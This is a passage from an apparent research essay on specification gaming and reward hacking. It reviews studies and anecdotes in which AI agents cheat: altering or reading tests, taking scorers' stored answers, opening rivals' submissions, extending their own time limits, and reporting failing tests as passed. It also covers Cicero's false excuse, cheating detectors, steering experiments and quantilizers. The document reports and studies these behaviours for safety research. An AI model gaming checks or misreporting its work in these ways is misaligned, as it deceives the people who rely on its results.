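Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cheat in about half of all runs, but their rates within individual categories are very different. Fable read the hidden marking criteria in 90 per cent of the drawing competitions, and Astra never did. Astra looked at another candidate's story seven times as often as Fable did. The overall average would therefore be a poor predictor of either agent's behaviour in most categories.

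Across the nine agents, the published rates for creative writing and biology are very closely correlated (0.96), while those for creative writing and software engineering are barely correlated (0.15). With nine agents and 45 possible pairs of categories, some correlations will be high or low by chance. The correlation between creative writing and biology also has an obvious explanation, because both tasks contain a log file that leads to a rival's work. Categories may correlate more because they share an exploit than because their subjects are similar. These figures favour partly separate causes, with some shared ones. A property cluster covering all forms of gaming would require higher correlations overall.

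Small changes in wording also affect how often agents cheat. In the chess task, Phan and colleagues replaced a request to beat the best chess programs with one to demonstrate ability against other players, and cheating fell sharply. Reminders to work independently or not to cheat reduced the rates for many agents, but Gemini 3.8 Flash had a higher rate after being told to submit its own work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning assignments and found that a warning about valid methods lowered the cheating rate by 24.4 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 8.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The warning made no significant difference for four of the seven agents tested.

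*BAITBENCH* also found that the type of shortcut mattered more than the warning. Across all seven agents, the rate was 82.5 per cent where the same entities appeared in both the training and test data, 72.5 per cent where near-copies did, and 16.3 per cent on a classification task with no real signal. Agents may be more willing to use a leak in the data than to invent a result, or they may not have realised that using the leaks was improper. If some agents made an honest mistake about method, those cases have a different cause from deliberate cheating.

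### A state that precedes cheating

Researchers can also look for a common cause inside the model. As a language model runs, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. A consistent difference between two sets of activations can often be treated as a direction that represents a concept. Researchers can test whether the concept affects behaviour by adding or subtracting that direction while the model runs, which is called steering.

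Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, used this method to test whether models cheat when a task is going badly. They had Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B write stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or merging code. In some stories the task went well and in others it went badly, but none mentioned cheating. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave a direction they call task badness. To check it, they told the models that a fix had failed the tests for the first time, the second time and so on, up to the twentieth. Task badness rose with the number of failures and levelled off after about ten. It did not rise when they instead varied the number of seconds the test had taken, which was in the same message.

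They then tracked task badness as Qwen worked on programming tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. In the ten turns before Qwen first altered a test, task badness rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the activations' overall size. In runs where Qwen never cheated, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. After Qwen had altered the tests, task badness fell to 0.8 per cent, near its level on tasks that could be solved, but it stayed high in runs where Qwen kept failing without cheating. No fixed level separated the cheating runs from the honest ones, since 73 per cent of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which the cheating runs cheated.

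Steering gave causal evidence that task badness contributes to cheating. On a task where Qwen normally cheated in 97 per cent of runs, subtracting a moderate amount of the task badness direction reduced this to 39 per cent. Subtracting a direction for desperation reduced it to 64 per cent, and a random direction made no difference. On another task, adding task badness raised cheating from 41 to 87 per cent. Subtracting twice the moderate amount ended the cheating, but the model then reported failing tests as passed, so this was not a real improvement. The amounts that changed behaviour were also about ten times larger than the natural rise in task badness before a cheat, which suggests that task badness accounts for only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

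The important test for a common cause is whether the same state leads to different exploits. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also gave Qwen solvable programming problems along with a forbidden function that returned the answer. Task badness again rose before Qwen used the function, but only five runs involved cheating. In GPT-OSS, subtracting the task-badness direction reduced use of the function from 18.7 to 4.0 per cent. But adding it did not increase cheating, and task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Gemma cheated more on *ImpossibleBench* when the researchers added task badness and less when they subtracted it.

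The pattern did not hold on a task from *CheatBench*, where Gemma had to produce work for a client and could open a competitor's submission. Steering had no effect there. In most runs where Gemma cheated, it did so after at most one rejection, and its reasoning gave no clear sign that it regarded opening the file as wrong. So repeated failure seems to be a shared cause of some deliberate exploits in code, but not of an exploit that the model may see as permitted. On this evidence, at least two causes can produce the same recorded behaviour.

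*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives partial behavioral support for the idea that failure builds pressure to cheat. It placed five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text-based games with checkable exploits, and found that greater difficulty led to more cheating for most models and games. Telling the models that the stakes were high made little difference, so the pressure seems to come more from the state of the task than from how the prompt describes it. When the models kept a memory between games, those that had cheated once tended to cheat again. Cheating in one game can therefore cause cheating in the next, which makes forms of gaming within one long session more alike than those in separate sessions.

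### Whether detectors trained on one exploit recognise others

If exploits share an internal cause, a detector trained to spot that cause in one exploit should recognise others. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained such a detector on activations from two versions of each model, one trained on ordinary data and one trained only on examples from *School of Reward Hacks*. It then tested the detector on versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, with between 5 and 90 per cent cheating examples. These models were new to the detector, but the exploits came from the same dataset, so the test does not show whether different exploits share an internal signature.

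Beigi and colleagues tested detection across exploits. Their detector reads the internal activations of the reward model, which scores the answers, rather than those of the model that cheats. After training on one of three problems (sycophancy, padded answers and gaming code), it helped to suppress the others. This is evidence that the exploits leave a similar trace in the reward model, but not yet that they have the same origin in the model that produces them. The researchers chose the training examples partly by whether an answer had gained more reward than the preferred answer while moving the reward model's activations in an unusual direction. Because that criterion is the same for all three problems, the detector may have learned to recognise when the reward model is pushed beyond the range where its scores are reliable. We would expect that to happen in all three cases anyway, since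 the reward model is a proxy in each.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read only the text of a transcript, using eleven public datasets of reward hacking, by which they mean much the same as specification gaming. They measured each detector by the chance that it gives a cheating transcript a higher score than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Language models did well without special training, and the best reached 0.962. This shows that a capable reader can apply a general description of gaming to many forms of it, but it is little evidence about what causes them.

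A harder test is to train a detector on some datasets and test it on another. Quan and colleagues did this with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, leaving out one of six datasets at a time. Average performance on the omitted dataset rose from 0.859 to 0.895, with gains on five of the six, but performance on *School of Reward Hacks* fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A different training method produced a small, statistically insignificant gain on that dataset instead. The drop therefore came at least partly from how they trained the detector, and we cannot attribute it to a special type of exploit.

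The detectors did no better than guessing when the format changed. One trained on free-form answers scored 0.997 on new free-form answers but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions. One trained on multiple-choice questions scored 0.999 on that format but 0.492 on free-form answers. Sycophancy appears only in the multiple-choice data, so the type of exploit changed along with the format, and the result doesn't favour one cause over several. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test the same exploit in both formats and different exploits in the same format.

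Measuring separate steps in a model's thinking might give a clearer answer than a single score for cheating. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) proposes to use a model's activations during training to track its assessment of whether a solution is correct, its prediction of whether the solution will pass the proxy, and its reasoning about exploits. At each stage, the model is shown the same set of programs, which includes fully correct solutions, honest attempts that pass the proxy's tests but only part of a stricter check, exploits, and ordinary failures. A model that predicts that an incorrect program will pass has learned something about the scorer, even if it has never used that knowledge to cheat. If the same prediction came before test tampering in one model and before flattery in another, that would be much better evidence of a common cause than two exploits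 appearing together.

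## Whether a category defined by human intention can be natural

Researchers who test language models for gaming decide which runs count by asking what the user or designer wanted. This raises the objection, for every type of optimizer, that the category depends on what people want rather than on the behaviour itself. A weed is a plant that grows where somebody doesn't want it. A poppy is a weed in a wheat field but not in a flower garden, and studying the poppy alone won't show whether it is one. If "specification gaming" works like "weed", it labels behaviour the designer didn't want rather than describing a type of behaviour, and we should not expect its cases to have much else in common.

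### One search, two verdicts

The objection is strongest when the same kind of search produces something people admire. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board, though players learn to make that move only on the third or fourth. Some onlookers thought the person placing the program's stones had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. Professionals now study the patterns that AlphaGo's successor discovered.

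David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, describes its training as a long series of tiny discoveries. The system constantly tries new strategies and keeps whatever works against its current self. Exploits arise in much the same way. *AI Finds A Way* concludes that the same optimization process, which it calls "agnostic to human intent", produces both breakthroughs and exploits. FunSearch produced both in one project. It tampered with the stored answer its evaluator used, and also found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. Those solutions helped researchers make the largest improvement in 20 years to one of the problem's known bounds.

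Suppose DeepMind had instead wanted a practice partner that plays as a strong professional would, and had trained it to win because strong professionals usually win. Move 37 would then have improved its chance of winning, which was only a proxy, without being a move a strong professional would play. The same move by the same network in the same position would have been a case of specification gaming.

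Something similar happened with a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a controller to keep the plasma stable. It amazed the physicists who ran the reactor by doing so for two seconds, using coils meant for a different purpose. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team never to use it again, because it strained the machine and might eventually break it. The team then successfully retrained the controller without those coils.

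The physicists had presumably never wanted the strain, so their purpose hadn't changed and they had only failed to state part of it. But if the reactor had been due for demolition, they might not have minded the strain. The table shows the same contrast for four behaviours.

| Behaviour | Purpose | Verdict | Alternative purpose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Win at Go | Discovery | Play like a professional | Gaming |
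| Using the wrong coils | Stable plasma in a lasting machine | Gaming | Stable plasma in a machine due for demolition | Discovery |
| Humanoid gliding on its hips | Find varied gaits | Discovery | Walk upright | Gaming |
| Boat circling in the lagoon | Finish the race | Gaming | Find flaws in the game's scoring | Discovery |

### What would be left

If the objection is right, the natural category is wider than specification gaming and contains every solution the designer did not foresee, welcome or not. We could still predict, for instance, that a stronger search should find more unforeseen solutions of both kinds, and that restricting the search should reduce both. The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, which discourages a policy from departing from a baseline, would have counted against Move 37 if the baseline had been professional play. But we could not predict what share of the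 unforeseen solutions will be harmful, since that would depend on what each designer happened to want.

The wider category also depends on the designer's mind, because it is defined by what the designer foresees. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched, in simulation, for arrangements of optical equipment that would entangle photons in complex ways. He calculated that the equipment he allowed could produce at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but the program found a way to produce 10. It had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn didn't know about. A colleague who knew the technique might have foreseen the result. The wider category would also leave out some gaming that designers do foresee, like the cleaning robot's use of the rug. Only the category of all high-scoring solutions doesn't depend on the designer's mind at all, and it includes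 the solutions everybody expected.

Krenn's result also shows where the comparison with weeds is misleading. If the tenth dimension had come from a bug in his simulator, it would have been an exploit. Krenn would have wanted the same thing in both cases, and the difference would have been in how photons behave. A designer's wishes determine what counts as success, but not whether a given solution succeeds.

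Poison is a better comparison, because whether a substance is poisonous depends on the animal. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not, in ordinary amounts, to people, and toxicologists can predict its effects reliably once they specify the animal. Specification gaming likewise depends on how a behaviour relates to a proxy and a target, and we can specify the target. But the comparison holds only if the target has causal effects. A dog's body helps cause the poisoning, whereas a designer's intention may have no further effect once the scoring rule is written.

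### Whether wishes do any causal work

Khalidi argues that a kind can depend on minds and still be real. Money exists only because people accept it as payment, but it also has effects that people do not control, such as the damage from a speculative bubble. Khalidi's test is whether the members of a category share causal properties and take part in the same causal regularities. Relations can pass this test if they belong to a working causal system. Having once been in Khalidi's car does not pass, because nothing regularly follows from it.

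Layzell's wish for an oscillator led him to write the fitness function and to reject the circuits that had merely picked up radio signals. It had no effect while the computer was breeding and scoring circuits. A designer's wish therefore continues to have a causal role only if somebody keeps inspecting the results and acting on them.

Where people do this, specification gaming may show what the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect. In Khalidi's example, when people begin to classify corporal punishment in schools as child abuse, some teachers stop and others do it more covertly. Because the practice has changed, people may then revise the classification. Developers who classify a behaviour as gaming usually penalise it, and the next model may then game less or, as OpenAI found, game in ways that are harder to detect. Nobody penalises a discovery like Move 37, so repeated disapproval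 gives exploits a different history from discoveries, even if the same search produced both.

Khalidi adds that the people being classified need not be aware of the classification. A child diagnosed with an attention disorder may behave differently because adults treat the child differently. The loop could therefore operate on evolved programs, and something like it occurred when Wilke discarded his fast copiers and the survivors were programs that stopped copying during the test. Weeds also fit this pattern to some extent, because gardeners pull up the plants they don't want and those that persist tend to regrow quickly or set seed early. The loop supports predictions only about systems that somebody monitors and corrects, which excludes an optimizer that runs once without supervision.

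### Artefacts and the limits of convention

Trained systems are artefacts, and philosophers disagree about whether artefacts form real kinds. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) summarises the dispute. Antirealists argue that artefacts are products of human intention and lack the inner principles that govern how living things develop and survive. They also argue that an artefact's function doesn't settle what it is. For example, nobody can sit on a folded chair, so it is unclear whether it is still a chair.

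The philosopher E. J. Lowe replies that complex machines such as clocks and engines do have such principles, namely the engineering laws by which their parts work together. Carrara and Vermaas propose that an artefact's identity depends on its function and something further, such as its operating principle. On these views, an intended function can help define a real kind, but only together with facts about how the thing works.

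Specification gaming looks weak by this standard. The intended outcome enters its definition only as something the system did not achieve, and a system can miss an outcome in many ways. Clocks may form a kind, but clocks show the wrong time for unrelated reasons, such as worn gears, flat batteries or careless owners. A defender has to supply a principle that unifies the cases. The best candidate is a process in which a search reaches a gap between proxy and target, and a signal that measures only the proxy preserves the result. The intention then helps to locate the gap, and the rest of the process explains the behaviour.

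Ferrario goes further and makes human requirements part of what an AI system is. On this theory, two systems of a given kind are the same if they perform the same technical function and meet the same criteria of trustworthiness to a compatible degree. The criteria depend on where and how people use the systems. Anyone who accepts this theory will not be troubled that the verdict on the tokamak controller depended on its setting. But the theory assumes that sort of dependence, so it can't persuade someone who thinks real kinds must be free of it.

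In *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, Ereshefsky and Reydon allow natural kinds to depend on people materially or causally, but not constitutively. A synthetic chemical depends on people materially because somebody had to make it. A psychiatric disorder may depend on people causally, when doctors' beliefs about it affect how patients behave. In both cases, researchers can form hypotheses about the kind and find out that they were wrong. A category depends on people constitutively when human decisions alone settle who or what belongs to it. For example, the Canadian government decides what a Canadian permanent resident is, and no experiment could show that its definition was wrong. Khalidi is more lenient, since he regards money as constitutively dependent on minds but still real.

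Specification gaming depends on people in several ways. The dependence is material because people built the evolved circuits and trained the models, and the looping effect is causal. The definition is also a convention that researchers adopted for a purpose, and a designer's wishes fix the target in each case. But it is a matter of fact whether a behaviour raises the proxy and whether it serves the target. The StarCraft team, for example, mistook the rising reward for progress until they watched the battles.

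The possibility of misclassifying a case is not enough to make a category a natural kind, since an official can also be wrong about whether someone is a permanent resident. The classification must rest on a claim that could turn out to be false. According to Ereshefsky and Reydon, which claim that is depends on the classification's aim. Biologists who sort organisms by interbreeding to find groups that evolve together rely on the claim that interbreeding produces such groups. Someone who uses "specification gaming" to predict how systems respond to a stronger search or a repair relies on the claim that a gap between proxy and target causes those responses, and experiments could refute that claim. Someone who uses the term only to list outcomes that disappointed designers relies on no such claim.

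On this account, a classification either has support in the world or lacks it, but it can achieve its aim to varying degrees. Specification gaming could therefore have that support and achieve its aim only moderately well, which would fit the uneven evidence about transfer and remedies. However, the account is permissive enough that "weed" might also qualify, if an agronomist uses it for the plants that invade ploughed fields and asks why they succeed there. The account answers the objection that a category defined partly by wishes can't be natural, but it doesn't show that specification gaming is a useful category.

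### Whether other inquirers would need the category

A category might also count as natural because it is useful to people who don't share the designer's wishes. *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) develops this idea. Franklin-Hall accepts that which categories are natural depends partly on us, but wants to avoid making it depend on our whims. Even if people cared only about picking out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium, those four objects wouldn't form a natural kind.

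Her solution is to consider inquirers whose interests and mental abilities differ somewhat from ours. Natural kinds match the categories that would help both us and most of these inquirers represent, predict and explain the world. She compares them to the neck of a bottle because inquirers with different purposes would all arrive at them. The category of neurons is an example. Neurons contribute to so many abilities in so many animals that scientists who wanted to explain quite different behaviours would still need the category. She calls a category neutral if it serves one group but not the other. The gardener's "weed" is probably neutral, since a botanist who didn't care about gardens would have little use for it.

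We can ask the same about specification gaming. Someone who cared only about how far a search can reach would group Move 37 with the boat in the lagoon, in line with the weed objection. Someone who wanted to know why a measure stops tracking what it used to track would separate them. In Go, winning was both the score and the aim, so AlphaGo had no gap to exploit. In the boat race, it was possible to score points without achieving the aim.

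Researchers in fields far from AI have taken the second interest. In their article on proxy failure, John and colleagues find the pattern in workplace targets and in peahens' choice of mates. A peahen designs nothing, and her "target" is healthy offspring whether or not she has any idea of it. So if researchers in neighbouring fields converge on a category, it is likely to be the divergence of a proxy from a target, with human intention as one of several things that can set the target. Like the category of unforeseen solutions, this one is wider than specification gaming, but it covers different cases, including the peacock's tail but not Move 37.

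Ereshefsky and Reydon object that Franklin-Hall's test can't be carried out, because nobody can check which categories hypothetical inquirers would choose. Looking at existing disciplines avoids part of this difficulty. But economists, ecologists and AI researchers read one another's work, and John and colleagues set out to find a common pattern, so the fields' agreement is weaker evidence than if each had arrived at the category independently.

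### When the system represents the wish

The weed objection relies on the fact that a designer's purpose can change without any change in the system. This is true of an evolved circuit, which has no access to anyone's purpose, but it need not be true of a language model, which can read a statement of what the user wants and infer more from the context. *AI Finds A Way* argues that such models give the optimizer an understanding of norms and expectations that it can learn to exploit. In one of its cases, a code-writing model added misleading comments, and the AI system judging the code relied on the comments instead of the code.

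The best evidence that intention can make a causal difference comes from an Anthropic experiment. Models that learned the same exploit misbehaved far less in other ways when the training instructions presented the exploit as acceptable. The developers' stated wishes changed what else the model learned, whereas a gardener's decision to like poppies has no effect on the plants.

A model can also represent a wish without the wish having much effect on what it does. In METR's tests, o3 replied that its plan to take the scorer's answer didn't fit the user's intention, yet instructions to solve the task as intended hardly reduced its cheating. The user's wish seems to have had almost as little effect on that behaviour as the gardener's, so the objection mostly stands.

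We also cannot infer from sophisticated behaviour alone that a system represents anyone's wishes. Cicero, a program from Meta that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, often stopped writing to an ally it was about to betray. Afterwards it apologised and claimed not to have seen the ally's message in time. The silence can be explained without assuming that Cicero was managing the ally's expectations. Its messages had to match its plans, and a separate filter rejected any message that would put it at a disadvantage, so no honest message got through. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, presumed that the excuse came from the training data, where people often say such things after a silence.

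A more direct experiment would keep the task, the tests and the score the same and vary only what the model can tell about the user's wishes. If the cheating changed, the model's representation of those wishes would be part of the cause. Rewording the chess task in *CheatBench* came close to this experiment, and cheating fell sharply, but the new wording also changed the stated goal.

Even a clear result would concern the user's wish as the model represents it, which may differ from what the user actually wants. Gemma may have believed that it was allowed to open the competitor's submission, and its runs counted as cheating because the task's designers intended otherwise. A model might also take a shortcut that it believes the user would forbid but that the user would welcome. The first case is specification gaming and the second is not, but the second may be better evidence of how the model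 will treat other users' wishes.

For language models, then, the category that best withstands the weed objection is acting against what the system thinks the user wants. Unlike specification gaming, this category excludes honest mistakes and every evolved circuit, and it includes disobedience that happens to please the user.

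## What can be projected onto future optimizers

If specification gaming is a kind in any useful sense, evidence about older optimizers should have helped people predict how newer ones would behave. We can check this against one past example, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Joel Lehman and colleagues released as a preprint in 2018, before today's kind of coding agents existed, and published as an article in 2020. Every case in it comes from evolutionary algorithms.

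### What a reader in 2018 could have predicted

One of the 32 anecdotes is close to the coding agents' situation. GenProg repairs faulty software by breeding variants of it and favouring those that pass more tests. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely each program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and it and all its peers then received perfect scores. In a third project, which limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping didn't count towards the limit.

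A reader in 2018 who expected language models to one day write software scored by tests could have predicted from GenProg that some of this software would pass the tests without doing the work, some would interfere with whatever the scorer relied on, and some would get around limits on computing. All of this has happened. In METR's tests, o3 took the scorer's stored answer and redefined its equality test. The AI Scientist is a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. According to *AI Finds A Way*, when one of its experiments exceeded a two-hour limit, the system edited its code to extend the limit to four hours instead of trying to make the experiment faster.

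The reader could also have predicted that one repair would often not be enough. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and evolution produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air. In the experiment on self-copying programs, Charles Ofria stopped using the fixed inputs that had let the programs recognise the test. The programs then performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test and copying faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by comparing each program's copying rate with that of its ancestors.

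Other features of coding agents would have come as a surprise. GenProg had no information about a user, so nothing in its behaviour suggested that a system might cheat while reporting, as o3 did ten times out of ten, that its plan went against the user's intention. Every exploit in the collection also arose because selection had favoured it in that same experiment, so there was no hint that a system might cheat in a test that offered it no reward, or carry a habit of cheating from one task to the next. The collection did give some warning of deception. Some small robots that competed with one another evolved to give the light signal for food when they were at poison. Others still lit up at food but drove behind it so that their rivals could not see the signal. But these tactics developed over many generations, and the robots did not work them out on meeting a new rival.

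The collection would have misled a reader on some points about coding agents. It reports that changing GenProg's score or banning certain behaviours eventually led to properly repaired programs in every case, but some coding models responded to similar corrections in training by cheating in ways that were harder to detect. Another anecdote concerns evolved programs that filled up with useless code because it made mutations less likely to damage something important. A coding agent has no such reason to write useless code, since nobody mutates its programs at random.

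This test favours the view that predictions based on the pressure to raise a score carry over between optimizers, while those based on how a particular optimizer works do not. But the test is weak, because we know which anecdotes turned out to matter and a reader in 2018 did not. The best predictions also come from the anecdote whose task was most like the new one. GenProg and o3 are very different optimizers, but both produced programs that could reach the files or code that scored them. According to *AI Finds A Way*, a search has more ways to cheat when it produces programs than when it produces game-playing behaviour, because a program can affect the computer that evaluates it. A reader in 2018 would have learned much less about coding agents from the collection's 20-metre-thick lens, which met the formal requirements of an optics problem. The predictions' success may therefore be due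 more to the similarity of the tasks than to any similarity between evolution and language models.

### How the verdict on kinds changes the sample size

How confident the reader should have been depends on how many separate pieces of evidence the collection contains. A simple formula known as Laplace's rule of succession makes this clear. After a number of trials, it estimates the chance that the next one will succeed as

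(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that every chance of success between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial, and that the trials are independent and all have the same chance of success. With no trials, the rule gives 1/2.

Suppose a forecaster has 80 recorded cases of optimizers gaming an imperfect score and uses Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the probability that the next optimizer will do the same. If specification gaming is one kind and the cases are independent, the estimate is 81/82, or about 0.99. If the 80 cases come from only three mechanisms, and further cases of a mechanism merely repeat the first, the forecaster has three trials, and the estimate for an optimizer with a new mechanism is 4/5. The chance that it will not game its score is then 1 in 5 rather than 1 in 82. If specification gaming is not a kind at all, none of the cases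 is relevant, and the estimate is 1/2.

The number of kinds matters less when the next optimizer is of a familiar type. Suppose the 80 cases consist of 50 evolved systems, 25 reinforcement-learning agents and 5 coding agents, and that each group is a separate kind. The rule gives 51/52 for the next evolved system, 26/27 for the next reinforcement-learning agent and 6/7, or about 0.86, for the next coding agent. In practice, cases within a group are only partly independent. If the five coding agents descend from the same earlier model, for example, they should count as more than one case but fewer than five.

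None of these figures is a real forecast, because the people who compile such lists include only the cases in which gaming occurred, and the rule also requires a count of the cases in which it did not. If the 80 exploits came from 400 projects in which somebody looked for gaming, the estimate would be 81/402, or about 0.2. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in five of the nine settings they tested, so the rule gives 6/11, or about 0.55. But they built flawed proxies on purpose and used only reinforcement learning, so this figure is no guide to other optimizers or to ordinary proxies.

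We also can't tell how much the lists distort the true frequency of exploits. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. People with nothing surprising to report had no reason to write in. But the compilers believe that researchers usually publish only their final successful experiments, so many exploits never reach print. They propose surveying researchers in the field about how often they are surprised, which would be a first step toward estimating the frequency.

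Selection also affects the experimental literature. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The rating rested on two studies, which found low rates and did not establish that the behaviour arises in natural conditions. None of the 19 studies they reviewed, on this or other risks, scored highly for how well its results would hold in real use. They chose studies partly for influence, so striking positive results are probably over-represented. They add that weak evidence about models available up to mid-2025 places no limit on what more capable models might do.

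### Predictions for an unfamiliar optimizer

Suppose an engineering company designs control software for a water-treatment plant using a new search method that works by neither breeding nor trial and error. The company scores each design by its running costs and by a sensor that measures how clean the water is. The table lists what a forecaster might predict, what each prediction assumes, and which account of kinds would justify inferring it from past cases.

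| Prediction | Assumption | Account of kinds that licenses it |
|---|---|---|
| Some high-scoring designs will leave the water dirty | The score leaves something out, such designs are within reach, and the search presses for the highest score | Functional kind |
| After engineers block one exploit, another will appear | The block leaves the pressure and other gaps in place | Functional kind |
| If a trained model does the scoring, the search will find designs it misjudges | The search can reach designs unlike the model's training examples | Functional kind, perhaps a narrower one for learned scores |
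| A larger search will game more | Exploits outscore honest designs over the whole run | Functional kind, plus a separate estimate of reach |
| Penalising designs far from a trusted one will reduce gaming | Exploits lie far from the trusted design, as they did in earlier systems | Homeostatic property cluster |
| The system will use similar exploits at other plants | It stores general habits as well as particular designs | Narrower cluster of systems with similar training |
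| The system will hide exploits from an inspector it has not met | It can predict what the inspector will notice | Narrower kind of systems that represent their judges |

If specification gaming is only a name, past cases support none of these predictions.

A hybrid of old and new methods provides some evidence for the prediction about trained models. Rainbow Teaming uses evolutionary search to find prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, and another trained model judges the responses. In *AI Finds A Way*, Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, reports that the search also found prompts that fooled the judge into marking safe responses as unsafe. He thought the prompts were too unlike the data that both models had learned from. The same thing seems to have happened with the wedding parties, where reinforcement learning trained a language model to score well with a learned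 judge of sentiment. A finding about learned scores has thus carried over from one type of optimizer to another. The Rainbow Teaming researchers largely solved the problem by asking the judge to compare responses instead of scoring each one, and forecasters might try this elsewhere.

The prediction about larger searches is less secure. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack, using a reward based on a language model's judgement of what looked like progress. The agent was credited with success in 40 per cent of attempts, far more than earlier methods, but it never left the first level. Instead, it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster keep changing its appearance. When a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, the game environment recorded a success. Earlier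 algorithms had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspected that their reward had made the search more powerful.

A more capable agent can also have less reason to cheat. The Minecraft agent that made items appear without crafting them could not use those items to make better tools, so the trick gave it immediate reward but reduced its later reward. *AI Finds A Way* suggests that an agent that has learned to make the better tools reliably will avoid the trick. A larger search at the water plant might similarly find that a fouled sensor raises running costs later. Whether it games more or less would depend on whether exploits or honest designs score better over the whole period the company counts.

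A trial run with a weak search is also a poor guide to how a strong one will behave. According to *Embedded Agency*, the four forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimization becomes more powerful: regressional, causal, extremal and finally adversarial. Early tests of a new optimizer may therefore show only the milder forms. Adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating the proxy, and those that come from the system's own optimization won't appear until that optimization is powerful enough to produce them.

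### Optimizers that press less hard

The first prediction in the table assumes that the search tries to maximize the score. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each option the probability that some trusted source, such as a careful engineer, would choose it. It then ranks the options by the proxy, keeps the top ones that together make up a chosen fraction, *q*, of the base probability, and picks one of them at random.

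*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact definition. An option above the cut-off, with base probability P, is chosen with probability P/*q*. Options exactly at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities, and options below it are never chosen. Therefore, no option can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

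Suppose the careful engineer would produce an exploit once in 10,000 designs, and that every exploit outscores every other design. A search that examines enough designs and keeps the best is almost certain to return an exploit. A quantilizer with *q* set at 0.01 has a 1 in 100 chance of returning one, however much computing power it has. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples in which one is rotten. The protection weakens with repeated use. After 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one exploit is 63 per cent.

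Quantilization fails if exploits are common in the base distribution. Suppose that distribution comes from a coding agent that cheats in 30 per cent of its runs, roughly o3's rate on RE-Bench, and that *q* is 0.1. The best-scoring tenth of runs could then consist entirely of cheating, in which case the quantilizer would cheat every time. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. *q* also has to be chosen, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies a version of the idea to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, leaves open how an agent could adjust its threshold as it learns.

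Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains the intuition behind methods like quantilizers, which is that finding an exploit takes more optimization than finding the desired behaviour. But Lehman and colleagues observed that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than doing what the designer wanted. For example, returning an empty list is easier than sorting one. Quantilizers should therefore help with obscure exploits, like the one in NetHack, but do little about simple ones that are already common in the base distribution.

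A weak search tends to find the kinds of solution that are common among the candidates. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and expected them to use the textbook solution of making small steering corrections. Many spun towards the light instead. The settings that produce spinning fill a very large part of the search space, whereas the textbook solution needs a delicate balance. Spinning was not an exploit, because it worked well, but an exploit that filled as much of the space would be just as easy to find.

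According to Google DeepMind's document, limits on the amount of optimization are unlikely to be worthwhile, because they weaken the system's planning at everything it does. The document is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system optimizes. Training then never adjusts the system based on outcomes beyond a short horizon, so it creates no incentive for elaborate plans whose benefits come later. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) found that this prevented multi-step exploits in language-model agents when combined with feedback approving or disapproving each step. In one of their programming tasks, the agent writes tests and then the code to pass them. A single-step exploit could still be rewarded within the horizon.

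Predictions about gaming therefore depend partly on which optimizers developers will choose. If developers choose weaker ones despite the disadvantages, forecasters can't rely on cases that arose under strong optimization pressure. If they keep choosing the strongest optimizers they can build, the premise of the first prediction in the table still holds.

### Gaming in models from 2026

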